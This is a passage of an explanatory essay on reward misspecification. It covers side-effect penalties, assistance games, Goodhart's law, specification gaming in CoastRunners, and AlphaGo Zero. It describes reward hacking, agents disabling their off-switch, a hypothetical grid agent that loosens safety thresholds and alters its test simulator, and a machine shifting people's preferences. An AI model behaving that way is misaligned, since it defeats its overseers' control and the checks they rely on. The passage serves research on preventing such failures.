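In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, one remedy is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its current level. The robot that starts with 5 units on care would then stop at the even split. This is hard to do for things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried a general penalty for changing the world, which they subtract from the task reward.

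The penalty has to compare the present state with some other state, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how easily this goes wrong. In one of its gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. When the penalty compared the room with its starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the person eating it, which would have been an irreversible change. In another, the agent earns 50 points for rescuing a vase from a belt that will carry it to destruction. Some penalties compared the room with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The vase would then be broken, so the agent rescued it, collected the points, and put it back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

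Their solution is to compare each action with doing nothing for just that one step, and then to follow both possibilities forward to catch delayed effects. For the size of the change they use relative reachability. Let $R(x; y)$ measure how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with each step of the journey, and is 0 if the journey is impossible. With $s_t$ for the present state and $s'_t$ for the comparison state, the basic penalty is

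$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

which is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set $\mathcal{S}$. Breaking a hundred vases therefore costs more than breaking one, whereas a simpler penalty for making the comparison state unreachable charges the same for both. In a third gridworld, where a box blocks the way, agents with the simpler penalty pushed it into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and pushed it aside. Combined with the one-step comparison, relative reachability gave close to the best possible performance in all three worlds.

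Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachability with the ability to pursue other objectives, in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary objectives, which may be random. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the best total that the agent could still get on auxiliary objective $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent maximises

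$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Take two auxiliary objectives, one that needs an intact vase and one that needs a clear path to the window, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Knocking over the vase reduces the first to 0, so the fraction is 10/20. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the value that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.34. If walking around the vase lowers each objective by 0.1, the penalty is less than 0.01.

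Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. A normal agent, a relative reachability agent and a planning agent with their penalty did as follows:

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
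| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The relative reachability agent compared outcomes with what would have happened if it had never acted, which explains its failure with the vase. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their design choices, which included penalising gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue almost every objective better than one that is about to shut down, so penalising only losses doesn't discourage disabling the switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage changes that people want.

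Surprisingly, five random auxiliary objectives were enough to prevent side effects, even though none of them was related to what the designers wanted. Apparently, damage that interferes with one goal tends to interfere with many. But the penalty can also stop the agent from completing its task. Reaching the goal in these worlds ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue the auxiliary objectives. The reward for finishing is therefore $1 - \lambda$. When $\lambda$ was above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished.

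My main objection to both methods would be easy to guess from the word "gridworld", and Krakovna and colleagues raise it themselves.

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, and an office with 100 objects, each either intact or broken, has about $10^{30}$ states. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for some tasks. If a robot is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the penalty ignores any lesser harm that a crash would have caused, such as spilled coffee.

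*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three further limits of attainable utility preservation. The designer has to compute the best attainable score for every auxiliary objective, has no principled way to choose $\lambda$ for a given safety target, and gets no formal guarantee about how often violations will occur. The paper proposes an extension that accepts other scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for controlling error rates. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which is more useful for minor harms such as spilled coffee than for disasters, where even a single occurrence may be unacceptable.

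These penalties do little about hidden messes. Switching off a camera is easy to reverse and changes almost nothing in the office, so a low-impact robot could still do it.

### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

A penalty for all change penalises a robot for cleaning up a coffee stain as well as for breaking a vase. Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a robot could tell the two apart by looking at how people had left the room. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the method assumes that people have already arranged the environment to suit their preferences, and infers those preferences from the starting state before the robot acts.

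A robot finds an intact vase in a busy corridor. People who didn't care about the vase might knock it over on 5% of their walks past, and people who did care on 0.1%. After 50 walks, the vase would still be standing with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, if nobody cared, and about 95% if everyone did. Its survival is therefore about twelve times as likely if people care, so the robot can learn that the vase matters without a penalty, a demonstration or an instruction.

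Saisubramanian and colleagues' main objection is that the inference depends on knowing how quickly vases break when nobody looks after them. If the vase arrived this morning and only one person has walked past, its survival is hardly evidence. A stain nobody has had time to clean could also look like one people want to keep. Krakovna and colleagues add that the method uses the starting state as its standard, so they would expect it to interfere with changes other people make, as the agent did with the sushi.

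### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, and it may be reliable only in those. Inverse reward design, a method from 2017, therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The robot considers which other rewards would have led to the same good behaviour in those situations, and it remains uncertain about which one the designer intended.

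Suppose a designer has tested a robot only on grass and gravel, and the robot comes to a patch of lava. The written reward gives lava no penalty, and crossing it would save 5 points' worth of time. A robot that took the reward literally would cross. But a reward with a penalty of 100 for lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and gravel. If the robot considers the two rewards equally likely to be the intended one, crossing has an expected value of 5 − 50 = −45, so it goes around.

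This caution depends on what the robot assumes about unfamiliar things. If it considered a bonus of 100 for lava as likely as a penalty of 100, the two would cancel out and the robot would cross the lava to save time. The designer must either build in the assumption that surprises are usually bad, as Amodei and colleagues suggest, or have the robot give extra weight to bad possibilities.

Krakovna and colleagues object that the method relies on the written reward being right in the training environment. It may protect a vase that first appears after training, but not one that was in the room during training and that the designer forgot. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the method doesn't scale to large, complex settings, a limitation its inventors acknowledged.

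### Russell's uncertain machines

Stuart Russell generalises this idea from unfamiliar situations to all objectives. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he describes the "standard model" of AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He considers this approach a mistake. It works for chess, where the objective comes with the game. Elsewhere, people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly, and their errors do more harm when the machine is more capable. Russell and Norvig now make the same criticism in the fourth edition of their textbook, using the example of a self-driving car meant to reach its destination safely. Any road carries some risk, so a strict goal of safety would keep the car in the garage.

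Russell proposes that machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the formal version, now called an assistance game. A person and a robot play for the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each reward the person might have, and updates it by watching what the person does. Choices, commands, requests and even inaction count as evidence. Unlike an employee, the robot has no wishes of its own, so conflict can arise only from its uncertainty about the person's reward.

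Uncertainty helps when the robot can ask. Suppose it finds a cardboard box on a desk and thinks there is a 70% chance that the box is rubbish and a 30% chance that it is somebody's prototype. Throwing the box out is worth 10 if it is rubbish and −20 if it is a prototype. Leaving it alone is worth 0.

- Throwing it out without asking: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- Asking someone who always answers correctly: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

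The robot does better to ask, and for the same reason it does better to let someone switch it off before it makes a mistake. Russell and Norvig report that a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. If the robot were sure that the box was rubbish, asking and acting would both be worth 10, and the incentive would disappear. The robot must also have a way of learning more. Otherwise, Russell notes, its uncertainty reduces to a single average objective, and it acts like any other maximiser.

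An assistance game also differs from imitation, which copies people's mistakes. If an office worker keeps dropping cups, a robot in an assistance game can infer that the worker would prefer the cups whole, and so carry them more carefully than the worker does. But it can infer this only if it can identify dropping a cup as a mistake.

### Wrong priors and wrong models of people

Critics object that the robot's assumptions can be as faulty as a written objective. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the box is rubbish and believes that people answer wrongly 20% of the time. It calculates an expected value of 9.7 for throwing the box out and 7.88 for asking, so it throws the box out. If the box was in fact a prototype, the robot has destroyed it while following the theory correctly. A prior that gives prototypes zero probability is worse, because no evidence can then raise that probability.

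Russell's claim that a robot with a prior over possible rewards never makes people worse off on average holds only under assumptions about which rewards the prior includes and how biased it is. Giving the robot a broad prior makes those assumptions more plausible, but the robot then has more to learn and more reason to interrupt people with questions.

The model of human error is harder to fix. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that a chess player who made a losing move wanted to lose. He says machines must take account of how people think, including their limited computing power and their habit of breaking large goals into smaller ones. He also notes that researchers have extended assistance games to imperfectly rational people. But behaviour alone often fits several explanations. Someone who spills coffee every morning may be clumsy, or may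 not mind stains. A complaint about the carpet would help the robot tell which, so it has good reason to listen to what people say as well as watch what they do.

Another reply is to add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the robot's model of people. Turner and colleagues argue that attainable utility preservation makes an agent easier to correct without assuming a correct description of human rewards. They cite 2018 work by Ryan Carey showing that assistance games do need that assumption. The attainable utility penalty relies on different assumptions, such as a harmless way of doing nothing, so a robot that used both methods might avoid some mistakes that either alone would allow.

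Regular correction also reduces how much people have to get right at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can replace the proxy at intervals so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. Each round then improves the true utility, provided that the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Marklund and colleagues also recommend updating the objective as the agent works, but they leave the question of when this prevents catastrophe to future research.

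However, a machine that learns from people while also influencing them has a new way to game its objective. Russell warns that it may gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. An office robot that keeps breaking vases could satisfy the staff if they eventually stopped caring about vases. Russell also asks whether the machine should serve the 2022 version of a person, the 2035 version or some average of the two, and leaves the question open.

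## The boat-racing program that scored points without finishing

The office robot is imaginary, but in December 2016 OpenAI described a real program that gamed its objective. The program had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Most people still think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats.

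OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games because they assumed its score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The trained boat circled in an isolated lagoon instead of finishing, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

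The danger would have been hard to see from the scoring rule, because it depended on how quickly three particular targets reappeared. Suppose a normal race takes 100 seconds and passes 50 targets, while a circle in the lagoon takes 5 seconds and hits three. In 100 seconds the circling boat hits 60 targets, 20% more than a boat that races. If the targets took 7 seconds to reappear, the circling boat would hit only about 43, and a maximiser would do better to race.

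*Specification gaming* (DeepMind, 2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. As with the vacuum cleaner, a reward for partial progress is safe if the gains and losses add up to zero whenever the agent returns to where it started. The boat gained points on each loop because it lost nothing by going back for more targets. If it had instead earned points for distance forward along the course and lost as many for going the same distance backwards, circling would have earned it nothing.

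Besides more careful reward design, OpenAI proposed several research directions:

- **Learning from demonstrations.** The agent imitates how people complete the task. Since the vast majority of people would try to finish the course, the agent would too.
- **Human feedback.** People judge the quality of whole runs, or share control with the agent. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of feedback might have prevented the circling.
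- **Transfer from other games.** The agent trains on many similar games and infers a "common sense" reward, which would probably favour finishing because racing games usually do.

OpenAI also noted that the last of these could go wrong. An agent that had learned from games in which driving off the road carries a small penalty might treat it as a minor mistake even where the stakes are higher. A neural network that infers the reward may also give high values to situations that correspond to no sensible goal. OpenAI did not discuss the drawback of demonstrations, which is that a boat that copied average players would finish but race no better than they do.

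Ten years later, some language models still fail a simplified version of the race. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests them in Boat Race, a small gridworld with a visible reward and a hidden score for real progress. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 when its prompt left out the goal and 21.96 when told to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the reasoning version of the model, scored 48.42 without being told the goal. The paper concludes that unclear prompts are not the main problem. However, stating the goal closed more than half the gap between the two models, so a good part of the first model's failure may have come from misreading the goal rather than gaming the reward.

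### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The CoastRunners benchmark relied on high scores and good racing going together. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) worry that people now use the term so widely that its meaning has become ambiguous, and they distinguish four mechanisms.

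Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a landlord tests many cleaning robots and buys the one with the best reading on a dust meter. The reading $M$ is the true cleanliness $G$ plus an error. The winner is probably a good robot that also had a lucky reading. If $G$ and the error are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same variance, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2}$$

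so a robot that reads 4 points above average will on average be only 2 points above average. The landlord should still buy it, because a higher reading still means a cleaner floor in expectation. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

Goodhart's law is mild only if very large errors are rare enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that normally distributed errors produce a very weak version of the law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the law becomes strong, and among the top readings a higher reading goes with a lower true value. In a simple case of extreme errors, one dust meter in a thousand sticks at an absurdly high reading. The robot with the highest reading among 10,000 then almost certainly has a stuck meter, so the landlord has in effect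 picked at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal, as when a meter clogs more often in dirty rooms.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose $x$ spoonfuls of detergent improve a floor by $10x - x^2$ points, and households never use more than one spoonful. In that range, the simpler formula $10x$ is off by at most one point. A robot that maximises $10x$ will use all the detergent it has. If it has 12 spoonfuls, the predicted improvement is 120 points, but the floor gets 24 points worse. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. They also describe a change in regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. For example, scrubbing a varnished table improves it until the varnish is gone.

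Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure without changing what normally causes it. Cleaning products often make clean homes smell of lemon, so a person choosing between flats could use the smell as a rough guide to cleanliness. But a robot rewarded for the smell can spray lemon scent over a dirty floor. Similarly, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that a reward model may learn to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Causal Goodhart can happen even when the designer has misunderstood nothing. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, building many windmills in a windy area can slow the wind there.

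Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. If an office pays a cleaning firm for each spill it mops up, the firm's employees may spill coffee themselves. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after a story, which they describe as "supposed", that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The boat is mainly an example of extremal Goodhart with a change in regime. Among people who play CoastRunners as a race, a higher score probably does mean better racing. The circling boat scored more than a finisher could, and at those scores a higher score no longer meant better racing. The game counted the points correctly, so noise was not the cause. The boat could also reasonably be called a cobra effect, because the designers gave an agent an incentive and it found an overlooked way to collect the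 reward. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the mechanisms often occur together. The classification is useful mainly for choosing a remedy, since counting targets more accurately would not have helped OpenAI in the way that a more accurate meter would help the landlord.

### Traffic, epidemics and larger networks

*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether such sharp changes occur. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents on these proxies, using neural networks that differed in size by two to four orders of magnitude. They then scored each agent on the true reward. The table shows how the results changed as the networks grew.

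| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid policy | Health cost weighted too lightly | No | No |
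| Covid policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Smooth movement weighted too lightly | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Extra penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces financial cost | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. The designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slows the other traffic a little, while larger ones stop their cars on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars on the highway drive at 80 km/h while one car merges at 60, for an average of about 79. If that car stops and the others speed up to 90, the average rises to about 86, so the agent earns more reward even though the stopped car never gets to work.

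Some of the other failures depend on whose objective counts as the intended one. With the insulin proxy, the larger network reduced the patient's health risk more but used more insulin, so it did worse only for a patient who cares about the cost. With the Covid proxy, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It failed because the true reward also included the political harm of restricting people before clear signs of infection, though a health ministry might have preferred its policy.

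The "no" entries are only partly reassuring, because they describe what happened when the networks grew, and capability can increase in other ways. When Pan and colleagues trained an Atari agent for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the traffic environment, finer control of the cars' acceleration also reduced the true reward, while the proxy score stayed about the same.

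Checking that a proxy correlates with the intended objective may not reveal the problem. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the two rewards were clearly positively correlated both early in training and at the end, though not where the correlation was very high. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, usually from a smaller network. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, where guessing would score 50%. The best score was 89%, but every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

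### Where optimisation should stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in much simpler environments, such as small mazes and randomly generated worlds. For each environment, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

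They explain the turning point geometrically. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies make each policy a point in space, and together the possible policies fill a convex shape with flat sides. A reward function gives a direction in that space, because a policy's score is a weighted sum of its frequencies. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction improves both. But when the optimiser reaches a side of the shape, it can't go straight on, so it moves along the side in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

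In a simplified example, a robot can divide up to nine hours between floors and windows. The household values an hour on floors at 2 points and an hour on windows at 1, but the designer has swapped these numbers in the robot's proxy objective. An optimiser that starts at zero hours and follows the proxy's steepest increase adds two hours of windows for each hour of floors. It reaches the limit at 3 hours of floors and 6 of windows. Replacing the 3 floor hours with windows then raises the proxy from 15 to 18 but lowers the household's value from 12 to 9.

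Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping before the fall. Let $J_1$ be the proxy score, $\eta_i$ the point for the policy after step $i$, $R_1$ the proxy's direction within the space of possible policies, and $\theta$ the largest angle that the designer thinks the proxy and the true reward could have between them. The optimiser should stop as soon as

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

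The left side is how much the proxy improves per unit of distance. In the example the angle is about 37°, so the right side is $0.6 \times \sqrt5$, or about 1.34. The proxy improves by about 2.24 per unit until the robot runs out of time, and by only 0.71 after that. The rule therefore stops the robot at 3 hours of floors and 6 of windows, just before the household's value begins to fall.

The rule prevented every such fall in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule has to stop before any reward within the angle $\theta$ could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. If the designer's numbers had been right, the household would have lost 3 of a possible 18 points by stopping. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

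The designer also needs a reliable estimate of $\theta$. Expert judgements of the true reward can help, but if the estimate is too small, the fall can be as large as without the rule. Computing the exact shape is infeasible in large environments, because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. The researchers used approximate methods even in their small environments.

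### From a circling boat to a catastrophe

The circling boat harms nobody, but Marklund and colleagues study when a faulty proxy leads to disaster. Their bound, introduced with the office robot, sets the minimum information a safe objective must contain. A sufficiently capable agent whose objective contains less will perform below the safety threshold. The proof assumes that the objective is fixed, that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy, and that what the designer wants is independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about. The last assumption is questionable, because people often want things partly because they can get them.

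Under these conditions the danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but could not list all such tricks in advance.

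The result applies only to objectives that score outcomes, not to those that score actions directly, such as imitation. But Marklund and colleagues think that the great promise of superintelligence lies in doing things people don't know how to do, and that this depends on rewarding outcomes.

They also prove a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts by choosing evenly among the policies that look best to someone with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. It then shifts towards policies with high proxy scores, but is penalised for its KL divergence from the even choice. A number $\lambda$ sets how hard it pursues the proxy. If some of the starting policies may in fact be better than others, then however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some $\lambda$ will make the agent do better than at the start.

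Suppose there are 1,000 starting policies: 899 are ordinary and worth 0.5, 100 are good and worth 1, and one is a disaster worth 0. The proxy mistakenly gives the disaster 2 points, the good policies 1 and the ordinary ones 0. The agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is its proxy score. The average value is 0.55 at $\lambda = 0$, rises to 0.74 at $\lambda = 3$, then falls to 0.40 at $\lambda = 5$ and below 0.01 at $\lambda = 10$. The theorem guarantees that some useful setting exists for some proxy, but it doesn't show how to find that setting or proxy, and the gain may be tiny.

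The same three researchers propose a scale for how bad an outcome is in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Its top is the baseline value $V^{\varnothing}$, the value if nobody deploys the agent. The other reference point is the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, the value of a very simple course of events that is unrelated to what people want, such as a random arrangement of the world at every moment. For a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

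$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\varnothing}$$

If a household is worth 100 without the robot and 0 as a random heap of materials, a robot that breaks a vase and lowers the household's value to 99 is 0.01-catastrophic, and one that lowers it to 20 is 0.8-catastrophic. The CoastRunners boat was not catastrophic on this scale, because its circling left nobody worse off than if OpenAI had never trained it.

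The paper proves that the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value in a simple gridworld, where one choice of settings gives about 7.8 against 0. It argues informally that the same is true of a city that someone has spent a long time building in Minecraft, because a random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain no parks or buildings. In both cases people have already improved the world, and the scale may make no sense without that assumption. The paper doesn't predict how often catastrophes will happen. Its definition also depends on the programming language used to determine which course of events is simplest, though the researchers expect all common languages to give similar results.

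Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved. In one case, an agent looked successful because it sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game. The collection suggests that games produce so many of these stories because their designers refine the scoring over years to guide human players, and researchers often add shaping rewards. Either can leave the agent pursuing a proxy for the intended goal. The collection shows that such failures occur in many areas of machine learning, but not how often, because Dharna and colleagues chose cases that were surprising. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model would misbehave.

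### When a proxy is good enough

Proxies often work well, as OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the boat. Four of the nine faulty proxies in the study by Pan and colleagues did no harm as networks grew, and in about four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward did not rise and then fall. Neither figure estimates how often proxies work in real tasks, because Pan's team designed its proxies to be faulty and Karwowski's team generated its rewards at random. Marklund and colleagues, who are more worried than most, say that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards. Almost every proxy is hackable, so calling a proxy hackable doesn't distinguish harmless cases from harmful ones.

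They probably differ mainly in how far the optimiser can move from the behaviour on which people checked the proxy. Mild optimisation usually stays close to familiar behaviour, where a reasonable proxy still ranks most options correctly. Stronger optimisation is safe if the proxy's errors stay small at the extremes, or if raising the proxy's score never requires giving up something more valuable. A proxy's good record with a weak agent is therefore limited evidence that it will work with a stronger one, as the cars on the ramp showed. How much damage a failure does depends instead on what the agent controls.

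Human players of CoastRunners could also have circled in the lagoon, but most of them wanted to win the race, so the score was good enough for them.

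## Go and Diplomacy: programs that maximise and programs that copy people

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Its rules determine who has won, so a designer who wants a program to win can use the result itself as the objective instead of a proxy. A program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss can't score well without winning, which is what the CoastRunners boat did. Go is therefore a good game for comparing a maximiser that has the right objective with a program that copies people.

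AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, combined imitation with maximising. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with random moves and was given only the rules of Go.

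### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. Given a position $s$, the network produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a forecast $v$ of the result, between −1 and 1. The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and at each step it takes the move with the highest value of

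$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, p_a\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average forecast from earlier simulations that tried the move, $N$ is the number of those simulations, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the program explores. Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1. The network gave move A a probability of 0.5, and 80 simulations have tried it, with an average forecast of 0.1. It gave move B a probability of only 0.05, but 10 simulations have tried it, with an average forecast of 0.3. A scores 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.16 and B scores 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35, so the next simulation tries B. The search can therefore favour a move that the network initially gave a low probability.

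The share of simulations that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, $\pi_a$, which usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, searching before every move.
2. The rules determine the winner of each game. Every position gets a label $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
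3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's and its forecasts get closer to the actual results.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

The third step minimises

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The middle term is the one that behavioural cloning uses, with the search in place of the human expert. So AlphaGo Zero does a lot of imitating, but it copies a player stronger than itself, and that player improves whenever the network does. A collection of human games stays as good as it was on the day somebody recorded it.

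The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program greedily captured stones, like a human beginner. It then rediscovered corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. It learned ladders, a pattern of captures that people learn near the start, surprisingly late.

### The same network trained on human games

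To test how useful human games were, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same architecture to predict moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. It correctly predicted professionals' moves 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. On KGS games it had not seen, its accuracy was 60.4%. But AlphaGo Zero defeated the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training.

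A larger self-taught network, after 40 days, predicted 51.3% of the professionals' moves. It was a far stronger player than the three-day version and agreed with people slightly more often, presumably because professional moves are often good ones. It still agreed with them less often than the imitator did. The self-taught networks also forecast the winners of professional games more accurately, with a squared error of 0.177 after three days against 0.207 for the human-trained network. (Silver and colleagues state the reverse in their main text, but these are the figures in their table.)

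The human-trained player seems to have used the same kind of search as the maximiser, so it copied people when deciding which moves to consider and then looked for a win. A program that only copied people would probably have done worse. On the other hand, the KGS games were amateur games, and training on stronger players' games might have produced a stronger program. Some evidence suggests this wouldn't have helped enough. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that pure imitators of top-level Go players had not got past a middling expert level on online servers.

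AlphaGo Zero's two matches are weaker evidence about imitation. After 72 hours of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, using 4 specialised chips while its opponent used 48. But the older program also had an older kind of network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the architecture each added about 600 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means roughly a 75% chance of winning.

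The larger version of AlphaGo Zero, after 29 million games against itself, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same learning algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, so this match comes closer to testing whether a human start helps. Master also had hand-designed inputs, however, so the human games were not the only difference between the two programs. Both of the defeated programs had also gone far beyond copying people, so the matches mostly show one maximiser beating another.

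Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from searching during play. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, the latter slightly below the rating of the first published version of AlphaGo.

### The case for maximising outside Go

In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) said the program was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The same argument applies beyond Go. With more data and computing power, an imitator becomes a more accurate copy of the same people, while a maximiser gets better at the task. An imitator's objective also penalises any move that no person would play, however good. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised professional commentators but turned out to be strong, and a faithful copy of those professionals would hardly ever have played it. Imitators sometimes outplay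 the people they copy, for example by averaging out individual blunders, but they have no general way to keep improving.

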